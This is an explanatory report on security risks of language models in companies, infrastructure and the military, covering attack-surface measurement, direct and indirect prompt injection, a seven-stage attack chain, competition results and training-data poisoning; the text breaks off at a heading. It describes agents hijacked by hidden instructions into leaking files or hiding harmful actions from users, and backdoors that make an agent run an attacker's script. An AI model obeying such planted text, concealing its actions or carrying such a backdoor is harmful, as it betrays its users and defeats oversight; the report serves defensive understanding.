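# Security risks of language models in critical systems and the military

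## What does it mean to say a language model adds to a system's attack surface?

A system's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider can put data into it, take data out of it or make it act. A large language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has been trained on text and produces output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies, infrastructure operators and armed forces now build these models into work that people or ordinary software used to do, such as answering customers, sorting mail, searching records and running code. A language model adds to a system's attack surface because it takes in text that outsiders can write, and because many organisations connect it to private data or let it take actions.

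### From text to action

The model is one part of what an organisation deploys. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) calls the whole assembly a "large language model system", which includes prompts, document stores, memory, tools, monitoring software and the people who run it. The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that define the model's role and limits. When a user types a request, the software may fetch documents from a company store or the web and add them to the input before the model answers, a step called retrieval.

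Everything a language model reads is "glued together into a sequence of tokens", as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The software can add markers to show where each part came from, but the markers are tokens too. This allows prompt injection, which is text written so that a model treats it as an instruction its operator never gave.

The model's output is also only text. To turn it into action, the surrounding software offers the model a list of tools, for example one that searches files and another that sends messages. When the output contains a correctly formed request for a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the input, and the model produces its next output. A model that can take actions in this way is an agent. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, write the information behind an email agent's choice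 at step *t* as

C_t = ⟨P_sys, I_u, M_t, Ω⟩,

where P_sys is the system prompt, I_u the user's instruction, M_t the mail content retrieved by that step and Ω the set of available tools. An outsider who sends an email controls part of M_t and nothing else. The agent's next action, however, depends on all four terms together. The model itself never touches the mailbox; the software around it does, with whatever permissions somebody has granted.

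### Measuring an attack surface

The idea of measuring such openings is older than language models. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed counting a system's attack opportunities instead of its bugs. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*, turned this into a general method. They define a system's attack surface as a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩. M is the set of entry and exit points, meaning the routines that receive data from outside, directly or through another routine, or send data out. C is the set of channels, such as network connections. I is the set of untrusted data items, meaning the files, database records and other stored data through which the system and an attacker can pass data to each other.

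A plain count of these would mislead, since a routine that runs with full administrator rights is worth more to an attacker than one with few rights. Manadhata and colleagues therefore weight each item by its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker must spend to reach it. For a routine, damage potential depends on its privilege, because an attacker who subverts the routine gains that privilege. Effort depends on the access rights the attacker needs first. The measurement is then three sums of these ratios (der), one for each part of the triple:

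⟨Σ der(m), Σ der(c), Σ der(d)⟩.

They applied the method to two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus. All the routines in Cyrus run under one special account, which the researchers gave a privilege value of 4. Forty entry and exit points need no login (effort 1), so they contribute 40 × 4/1 = 160. Another 35 need an ordinary login (effort 3) and contribute 35 × 4/3, or about 47. The administrator and anonymous routines bring the total to about 384. Courier does worse on routines, with a printed total of 522, although the report's own counts and weights add up to about 474. Cyrus does worse on channels, at 3.25 against 2.25, so neither server is safer on every measure.

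The researchers chose the weights behind these numbers by judgement, and when they tried other weights on two file-transfer servers, the servers' ranking sometimes reversed. A large attack surface implies that an attacker can probably exploit a system's existing flaws with less effort and do more damage, but it does not imply that the system has many flaws. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, limit the metric to comparisons between similar systems, such as two versions of one product. Comparing a mailbox with and without an assistant is close to that case.

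### A company mailbox before and after

A firm's mail server stores messages and delivers them to employees. Anyone who knows an address can send a message, so outsiders can already put data into the server. Manadhata and colleagues counted users' mail files among the untrusted data of both servers they measured. But the server doesn't act on what a message says, so a request for the payroll file has no effect until an employee reads it and complies.

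The firm now adds an assistant that reads every message, searches the firm's files and sends replies.

| | Mail server alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text that can steer software | Login attempts, mail commands, message headers | Also subject lines, message bodies, attachments and any shared file that a search returns |
| Ways for data to leave | Mail that employees send; sessions of logged-in users | Also the assistant's replies, and any links or images in them |
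| Privileges within reach | Those of the server's own account | Also reading all mail and files, and sending in an employee's name |
| What an attacker needs | A flaw in the server, a password or a deceived employee | An email address and a message that works |

Under the metric, the channels hardly change, and the message body is still untrusted data. But a program with wide privileges now acts on that data, so the damage term rises while the effort term stays near its minimum. Wu and colleagues consider such an attacker, who knows the victim's address, has not broken into any device, account or server, and can do as much harm as the agent's permissions allow.

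The success rate of such messages depends a good deal on the attacker's skill. In controlled trials, Wu and colleagues found that standard injection templates succeeded 5 to 8% of the time, while attacks they designed for email agents succeeded in 74% of 480 attempts. They then tried the tailored attacks on 63 real email applications and hijacked every one, with fewer than two attempts on average before the first success.

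Security engineers classify the damage, as they would for any system, as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that data reaches only those entitled to it, and the assistant breaches it by forwarding the payroll file to a stranger. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay correct. An assistant that sends a customer false bank details, or leaves a warning out of a summary, violates integrity even if it reveals no secrets. Availability means that the service keeps working. Natanzi and Tang include attacks on availability that drive a model into long, expensive loops of tool use, which can use up a budget as well as overload a server.

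The assistant in the forwarding example is what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The sender of the email cannot open the payroll folder, but the assistant can. Six national cyber agencies describe a larger, hypothetical case in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). A firm gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. These actions look like the trusted agent's normal work in the logs, which delays detection.

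Such arrangements go against the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its current task needs. The agencies give two everyday examples of breaches, a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The assistant in the example resembles the second. It needs to read a message to summarise it, but it does not need access to the whole file store.

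### Three conditions for data theft

According to Willison, an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out. The mailbox assistant meets all three conditions in normal use. Access to mail is enough to meet the first two, because an inbox contains both the firm's secrets and messages from strangers.

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) built a contest around almost exactly this arrangement, with a simulated email assistant, a mail database and a tool for sending messages. At the hardest level, a simulated user asked the assistant about the second-quarter budget. The attacker's email had to be among the ten messages the search returned, get past the defences, and make the assistant send out a profit forecast from a different message. Across all levels, 839 participants produced about 208,000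 distinct attack texts. About 29,000 of them triggered the sending tool correctly, and about 3,000 did so without being detected.

That is a success rate of between 1 and 2%. It is not a reliable estimate of a real attacker's odds, because participants lost nothing by failing and the figure mixes easy and hard set-ups. It shows that an attack has to pass several stages and can fail at any of them. It also shows that a low success rate gives a system little protection if an attacker can keep trying without penalty.

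The test is useful because removing any one condition stops the theft. Willison reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases he had collected, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Blocking every route is hard because any tool that can make a web request can send data out, including one that loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks. Preventing the mailbox assistant from sending mail would therefore not be enough if its summaries could still display images from the web. Willison also points out that vendors cannot block these routes for users who combine tools from different suppliers themselves.

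The three conditions cover only theft. An attacker who wants to destroy or falsify something doesn't need a way to send data out. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the hypothetical example of an agent that installs software patches and has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, erasing the record of any intrusion.

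### Attacks, misuse and mistakes

Discussions of AI and security often treat three different problems as one. Someone who hijacks the firm's assistant is attacking a deployed model. A criminal who writes phishing emails with his own model is attacking with a model, and the firm faces that threat whether or not it has an assistant. An assistant that misreads an honest request and deletes the wrong folder has made a mistake, with no attacker involved.

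NIST, the US standards agency, made a similar distinction in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It asked about attacks through hostile data, models with deliberately planted backdoors (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off), and uncompromised models whose behaviour still causes harm. It excluded the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) instead classes both manipulating someone else's agent and using agents for espionage as "misuse". NIST's division is more practical for a firm deciding what to deploy, because tightening the permissions on its own assistant doesn't restrict a criminal's model.

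Stein cites agents in live use that deleted databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records without any attacker. They could do so because they had tools for irreversible actions. Such mistakes are relevant to the attack surface because an attacker who gains control of such an agent can use the same tools.

Some developers also confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its own safety rules. According to Willison, these developers often dismiss prompt injection because they do not much care whether a chatbot embarrasses its maker. How much they should care depends on the setting. Natanzi and Tang observe that text harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that has permission to change a database.

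### More systems, more openings, wider permissions

Wider deployment enlarges the attack surface in three ways. First, more organisations run such systems, including, as the six agencies note, operators of critical infrastructure and defence bodies. Second, each system tends to acquire more parts, and every tool, data source and memory store that a firm connects to an agent is another place where hostile text can enter. Third, a compromised agent can spread the compromise to other agents that trust its output.

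Agents' permissions are also growing. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools on 19,388 servers, all built to the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting agents to outside software. He separated tools that only read or analyse data from "action" tools, which change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending money. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total tool use. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Such tools are hard to reconcile with least privilege, because a tool that can click on anything has every permission of the account it runs under.

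Stein measured use by downloads, which he could match to only about a fifth of the servers. A download shows that somebody installed a tool, perhaps only to try it. Tools for software and IT work made up 90% of the total, so the trend is firm evidence about programmers but much weaker evidence about hospitals or power companies. Stein also cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically allowing at most ten steps before a person stepped in. A ten-step limit would still allow the mailbox attack, which needs only one step to find the payroll file and another to send it.

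## Why do language models obey instructions hidden in what they read?

The mailbox attack works because the assistant carries out a request in a message that the user only wanted summarised. Web programmers once had a similar problem with databases and found a reliable fix. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that language models have no equivalent fix. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which published the article in December 2025.

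### Why the database fix does not carry over

Most programs use a language called SQL to query databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by surname, and its programmer builds each query by inserting whatever the visitor types into a fixed command. A visitor who types a closing quotation mark can end the surname early, and the database will run the rest of the typed text as part of the command. An attacker may be able to copy or change the entire database through one field on a web page.

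A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer writes the command with a blank for the visitor's text, and the database interprets the command before filling the blank. No text the visitor enters can then change the command. If someone types an order to delete all customers, the database searches for a customer with that text as a surname and finds none.

David C gives a recruitment system as an example of the same mistake with a language model. The software instructs a model to score a CV against the job requirements and adds the CV to the input. One applicant has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The model processes the instruction and the CV in the same way, using both to predict the next token. Unlike the database, it never reaches a point after which further text can no longer alter the command.

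Developers can mark the CV as data and train a model to give less weight to instructions in such passages. According to David C, these methods add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not inherently make one. They help, and some models follow hidden instructions far less often than others. But training only makes a model less likely to follow the hidden line, whereas a parameterised query prevents a database from treating data as a command.

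David C prefers to describe the problem as one of confused deputies. An ordinary confused deputy is a bug that a programmer can fix by making the program check whose request it is carrying out and use only that person's permissions. With a language model there is no reliable way to check this, because its tool requests look the same whether the user's words or a stranger's email led to them. He therefore calls models "inherently confusable". Designers should assume that an attacker who can put text in front of a model may be able to use every tool it has. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be wrong for the job.

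He also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, which dates from the 1990s. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, by which time many websites had built SQL into their core without protecting it. Companies are now adding language models to most of their software, and he expects a similar wave of breaches if they ignore prompt injection as they do so.

### How much depends on present architectures

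David C writes that prompt injection "may never" be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be, but he bases this on what "current" models do. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim, also limited to current technology. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

A future language model might label every token with who wrote it, using labels that outside text could not forge. Some ARM processors do something similar with memory, tagging each region with its purpose and enforcing the tags in hardware. Labeling tokens this way would defeat attacks that imitate the markers between the user's words and other content, or that fake earlier turns of the conversation.

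Ignoring every instruction in the text it reads would not fully protect a model. A model that scores CVs for a recruiter has to let each CV influence its score, so an applicant could still look for wording that influences the score improperly without giving any order. Users also often want an agent to follow instructions it finds, for example when they ask it to work through the to-do list in a shared document. A programmer fixes in advance what a database will do, whereas an assistant is useful largely because its actions are not fixed in advance.

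The claim that this problem may never be solved therefore depends partly on how current models process text and partly on the work people give them. It is most convincing for a general assistant with many tools. If a model can only output a score from one to ten, a hidden instruction can still corrupt the score, but ordinary software can guarantee that the instruction does nothing else.

### Direct and indirect injection

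The line in the CV is an indirect prompt injection. OpenAI's safety report on one of its models, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), distinguishes direct from indirect injections by where the text comes from. In a direct injection, the user tries to override instructions that the operator or developer has given the model. In an indirect injection, someone else's content contains instructions meant to make an agent go beyond what its user asked for.

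The difference matters because it changes who the victim is. A customer who talks a shop's chatbot out of its rules is attacking the shop, which can at least see which account did it. The sender of a hostile email is attacking the assistant's user, who has done nothing wrong, and the sender needs no account with the assistant's operator.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, credit Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formalising the distinction. *Not what you've signed up for*, by Greshake and colleagues, dealt with indirect attacks on real applications with built-in language models. Researchers have since demonstrated many such attacks on commercial products.

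Attackers can also use indirect injection against many targets at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker does not need to choose a victim, since the same email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it and follows the instruction hidden in it. Schneier and colleagues note that attackers can also hide instructions in images or sound files if the model accepts those formats.

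### Seven stages of an attack

Security engineers call the steps an attacker must complete a kill chain, and they look for places to interrupt it. Schneier and colleagues regard prompt injection as only the first step in this chain. They call the hostile text "promptware" because it can behave like malware in a well-connected system. Their seven stages, applied to the mailbox assistant, are as follows.

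1. Initial access: the attacker sends an email, and the assistant reads it when an employee asks for a summary.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to set aside its safety rules, for instance by giving it a role to play. This is jailbreaking, with a stranger's email in place of the user's own prompt.
3. Reconnaissance: the model lists the tools, accounts and data within its reach. Ordinary intruders usually do this before they break in, but here the victim's own model does it for them afterwards.
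4. Persistence: the instructions lodge in the assistant's long-term memory, or simply stay in the mail archive, so that later searches load them again.
5. Command and control: the assistant fetches new instructions from the internet, which lets the attacker change the goal after the email has arrived.
6. Lateral movement: the assistant forwards the text to colleagues, or uses its connections to reach a calendar, a browser or another device.
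7. Actions on the objective: the assistant sends out files, transfers money or runs the attacker's code.

Schneier and colleagues illustrate the kill chain with two research demonstrations. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, researchers put instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the victim asked about upcoming meetings, Google's assistant opened Zoom and secretly streamed the victim's camera. *Here Comes the AI Worm* used an email containing instructions that made a mail assistant copy them, along with private data, into new drafts. When users sent those drafts, the instructions infected the recipients' assistants. Ben Nassi worked on both the worm and the kill chain.

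Neither demonstration included reconnaissance or command and control, so the seven stages are better read as a list of what an attack may involve than as steps every attack must take. Schneier and colleagues describe command and control as optional. Privilege escalation can be unnecessary too. An email assistant already has permission to forward mail, and no safety rule forbids forwarding in itself, so an attacker may only need to make the request look like part of the job. A defence that concentrates on jailbreaks would miss this kind of attack.

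The framework is more useful for showing where a defender might still stop the attack after the hostile text has got in. If the assistant cannot write to its own memory, the instructions have one fewer place to persist. If it cannot send mail without a person's approval, the worm depends on somebody approving an infected message, although users in the demonstration did so by sending the drafts.

### A public competition

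The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition in indirect injection, with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, whose models were among the targets, helped design the scenarios, as did the UK AI Security Institute. Participants saw the models under random false names, which made it harder to favour or avoid a particular company.

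In each scenario, an agent was already working on a legitimate task, and the participant could write in one place that an outsider might plausibly control, such as an email, a code comment or a web page advertisement. Eighteen scenarios involved agents that call tools, 15 involved programming agents, and eight involved agents that operate a computer through its screen.

To succeed, an attack normally had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and give the user no sign of it in its final reply. A program checked for the action by examining the agent's tool calls, and a language model scored how well the reply concealed it on a scale from 0 to 10. Nine scenarios used only one of these checks. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant for urgent emails. A fake marketing message contains an instruction to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the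 summary. The user gets a plausible summary and misses the deadline.

Dziemian and colleagues added the second requirement because most users see only the final reply. Many products also show a log of the agent's actions, but it is often too long and complicated for a person to check.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates cover 37 scenarios and exclude four from a preliminary round. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Overall, attacks succeeded most often against agents with tools (4.82%), followed by agents operating a screen (3.13%) and programming agents (2.51%). More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its attack success rate was weak and not statistically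 significant, and the company that trained the model mattered more.

The headline rates understate how often agents did something harmful, because they count only attacks that the agent also concealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed the attack in its reply in about 53% of those cases, which gives its headline rate of 8.5%. The more robust models took the harmful action 1 to 3% of the time. An attacker who wants to destroy data and does not mind being discovered would succeed more often than the published rates suggest.

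In other respects the conditions favoured the attacker. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked companies to turn off the filters that normally screen a model's inputs. Most of the models ran without step-by-step reasoning, although reasoning seemed to help the one model tested both with and without it. But each attack had to work in a single turn, whereas a patient attacker could spread one over several messages.

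Some attacks worked almost everywhere. Small variations on one participant's template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, the 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against the weak model Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. The methods that transferred best included fake markers and fake conversation turns, as one would expect if a model has to infer from the text itself who is speaking.

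### What repetition does to a low rate

A rate of 0.5% sounds safe, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.005, the chance that all *n* = 500 attempts fail is 0.995^500, or about 0.08, so the attacker has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker needs 139 attempts for an even chance of success, or eight at Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%.

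The competition's figures show that real attempts are not independent. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or about 324 per scenario on average. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, and participants had spread their attempts evenly, they would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios instead of 13.

Tests that repeat attacks on the same target support the same conclusion. The first row below uses figures for Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. The other rows use figures from Anthropic's September card. All the figures are for models without extra protection against injection, and the fourth column applies the formula to the second and third.

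| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Chance of a success if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, programming | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 27 of 40 scenarios (67.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5, programming | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 7 of 40 scenarios (17.5%) |
| Claude Fable 5, fixed set of attacks | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |

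The formula overestimates how much repeating an attack helps, because models are more vulnerable in some situations than in others. An average success rate combines situations where attacks work easily with situations where nothing has worked yet, and more attempts help little in the latter. Success also depends on chance, since the same text does not always work twice on the same model.

Attackers learn from their failures, which improves their odds. In the competition, successes against several models came faster after about 4,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a good template and reused it. But failures can also alert the defender. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works.

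Outcomes depend on each other in a different way when an attacker sends one email to many targets. If 500 firms use the same assistant with the same settings, their results will tend to agree. The formula's average of 2.5 successes could then come from many campaigns that achieve nothing and a few that compromise hundreds of firms at once. The 92% figure for a single firm is too exact to rely on, but a low success rate per attempt can still become a high risk for a system that reads thousands of outside messages.

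### Rates for current models

The laboratories' own figures have improved greatly since the competition. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that resistance to indirect injection had risen from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, and that resistance to direct injection was 99.99%. OpenAI has dropped two older tests because recent models had nearly solved them. At the remaining 0.21% failure rate, an attacker would still have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts. The result also comes from tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI uses in training too, so it may overstate the model's resistance to attackers who work differently.

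Anthropic published its figures for Claude Fable 5.1 in the same month. Gray Swan tested the model with 1,804 attacks from its competitions, chosen because they had worked on many models. An attack had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate with 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%.

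However, a fixed set of attacks goes out of date. The Decoder earlier reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test. The September card lists 4.8% for the same model, after an update to the test added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

An attacker that adapts succeeds far more often. Anthropic also tested Claude Fable 5.1 with a new version of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 programming scenarios used in the test. Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts and at least once in 38 of the scenarios. Anthropic's extra screening for injections cut the rate to 12.80%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 200 attempts in 36 scenarios. Anthropic considers this a stress test and not an estimate of real attacks, since a real attacker can't practice on the target beforehand. When an earlier version of Shade attacked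 the model in screen-operating tasks, only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded.

In the programming test, attacks succeeded only when a safety feature had passed the request to an older model. To limit misuse, Anthropic's software sends requests that resemble hacking to Claude Opus 4.8, and it did this with about 64% of the requests in the test. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. The safety feature therefore made it easier to attack the model's user, and a customer who chooses the newer model may in practice be relying on the older one's resistance.

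Models do worse in tests from outside the laboratories. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from November 2026, uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and attack methods that the company's researchers found in real products. Its attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. PromptArmor has an interest in finding weaknesses, because it is a security vendor and advertises the benchmark as having the highest success rates on leading models. The margins of error are also too wide to rank the best few models reliably.

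The gaps further down the list are too large for that explanation. Of the attacks, 91.4% succeeded against Grok 4.5 and 33.3% against its successor, Grok 4.7. But the rate was higher for the later Kimi K3.1 Pro (50.0%) than for the Chinese model Kimi K3 (31.4%), so newer versions were not always safer. A firm that updates its assistant to a more capable model could therefore make it easier to hijack, even if the assistant's permissions stay the same.

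## How can an attacker corrupt a model or its sources before anyone uses it?

An attacker can tamper with the text a developer trains a model on, or with the documents and software a firm later connects to it. In data poisoning, the attacker plants material in training data or a document store so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. The goal is often a backdoor, which standard tests can easily miss because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input.

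Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. In post-training, developers use much smaller sets of chosen examples to teach it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. Firms that adopt a finished model sometimes fine-tune it themselves, which means training it further on chosen examples.

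### The 250-document study

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the pretraining text, such as 0.1%. Larger models seemed harder to poison because they train on so much text. To test this assumption, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

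The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The researchers trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained some of the two smaller sizes on half or twice as much. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained every combination three times. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, which was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens.

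The researchers then gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its output, which is high when the tokens are hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so for a model with N parameters the 250 documents made up this share of the training text:

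(250 × 1,680) / (20 × N).

The poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well even though the share fell more than twentyfold. This may be because larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the diluting effect of more clean text. If the pattern holds, poisoning gets easier as training sets grow, because attackers have more places to plant the same number of documents.

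The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish. An attacker could use it in an availability attack, making a model useless on web pages that contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive post-training. In a related experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and it slowly weakened when training continued on clean text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the fair point that none of this proves 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data. Anthropic also said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

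### A backdoor that runs commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more harmful backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that type commands into a terminal. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's web address. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so the same backdoor can serve many purposes.

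The researchers compared two kinds of poisoned documents. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant answers the trigger with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a routine software fix. They also used two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any folder path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur on a target's machine without the attacker doing anything.

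Poison written as plain statements worked far better than poison that imitated conversations. In the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, folder paths triggered the command on 92.7% of prompts when the poison used plain statements, compared with 3.2% when it imitated conversations. The rare string triggered the command on 10.5% of prompts. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 tries produced the command, so a single try would succeed less often. Without the trigger, the models almost never produced the command, and they did as well on standard tests as models trained on clean text.

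These results required far more poisoned text, about half a million documents, or 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the gibberish study. So enough text to reliably make a model produce gibberish seems to make an agent run a command only occasionally, at least with the weaker trigger. Hu and colleagues did not test folder paths with so few documents.

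The success rate for folder paths rose with model size, from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but they trained only models that are orders of magnitude smaller.

### Getting text into a training set

Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into a training set at all, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They multiplied three probabilities:

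P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

The first figure comes from about 182,000 pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The filters in the last term remove low-quality and non-English pages. At these odds, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data. Most of those pages have no comment section, so only about 6,300 comments would have to appear on pages.

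That number is probably too low for a real attack. The test comments averaged fewer than 40 words, far shorter than the documents in the 250-document study. Graf and colleagues also inserted them into saved copies of pages, so no spam filter or moderator could delete them. Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. In the researchers' tests, this rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

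Graf and colleagues then trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these comments made up 0.1% of the training text, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning reduced the difference to 2.6 points. Smaller models kept more of the effect, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The experiments differ too much to show which trend would hold for a frontier model. One possible explanation is that clean fine-tuning changes a model's general preferences but rarely affects a rule about one unusual trigger.

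Protesters have already got deliberately corrupted pages into real training archives. Some website owners who object to AI companies copying their pages run software that feeds crawlers endless generated text, or code with deliberate errors. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl and one in FineWeb, the public dataset that Hu and colleagues used. They found defects in 66.5% of the code samples from one tool, Poison Fountain, but 93.6% of its code passed a public filter for training data, close to the 95.0% for genuine code. Text from another type of tool passed 16.4% of the time, and 91.9% after they added a full stop to the end of each paragraph. The filters judged a document's form, not whether its content was correct.

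Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy listed domains that have expired. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that about $60 would have bought enough domains to poison 0.01% of either of two large image datasets.

### Fine-tuning data and downloaded models

Fine-tuning sets are smaller and more carefully chosen than web text, so outsiders have fewer chances to tamper with them. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who supply the examples. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Again, the attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

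A reviewer who reads poisoned fine-tuning examples one by one may find nothing wrong. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a few examples with no harmful content, each answered only with a word of agreement such as "Sure", were enough to make a fine-tuned model give harmful answers.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. Suppose every poisoned example is a customer's question containing a code word, followed by a bad answer. A model trained only on these examples could link the bad answers to either the code word or customers' questions in general. Adding clean examples, in which customers' questions without the code word get good answers, teaches the model to link bad answers to the code word. A firm that tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that the batch is harmless.

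An attacker can also publish a model that contains a backdoor. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) calls this model poisoning, because the attacker controls the training procedure as well as the data. The review notes that the four most popular models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had more than 250 million combined downloads.

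A downloaded model's parameters may hide a backdoor, and some models come with code that runs when a firm loads them, which can include ordinary malware. Natanzi and Tang list digital signatures and isolated loading among the defences. Isolation limits what malware can do, and a signature shows that nobody has altered a file since its publisher signed it. Neither reveals a backdoor that was already in the model when the publisher released it.

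### Poisoning the documents a model looks up

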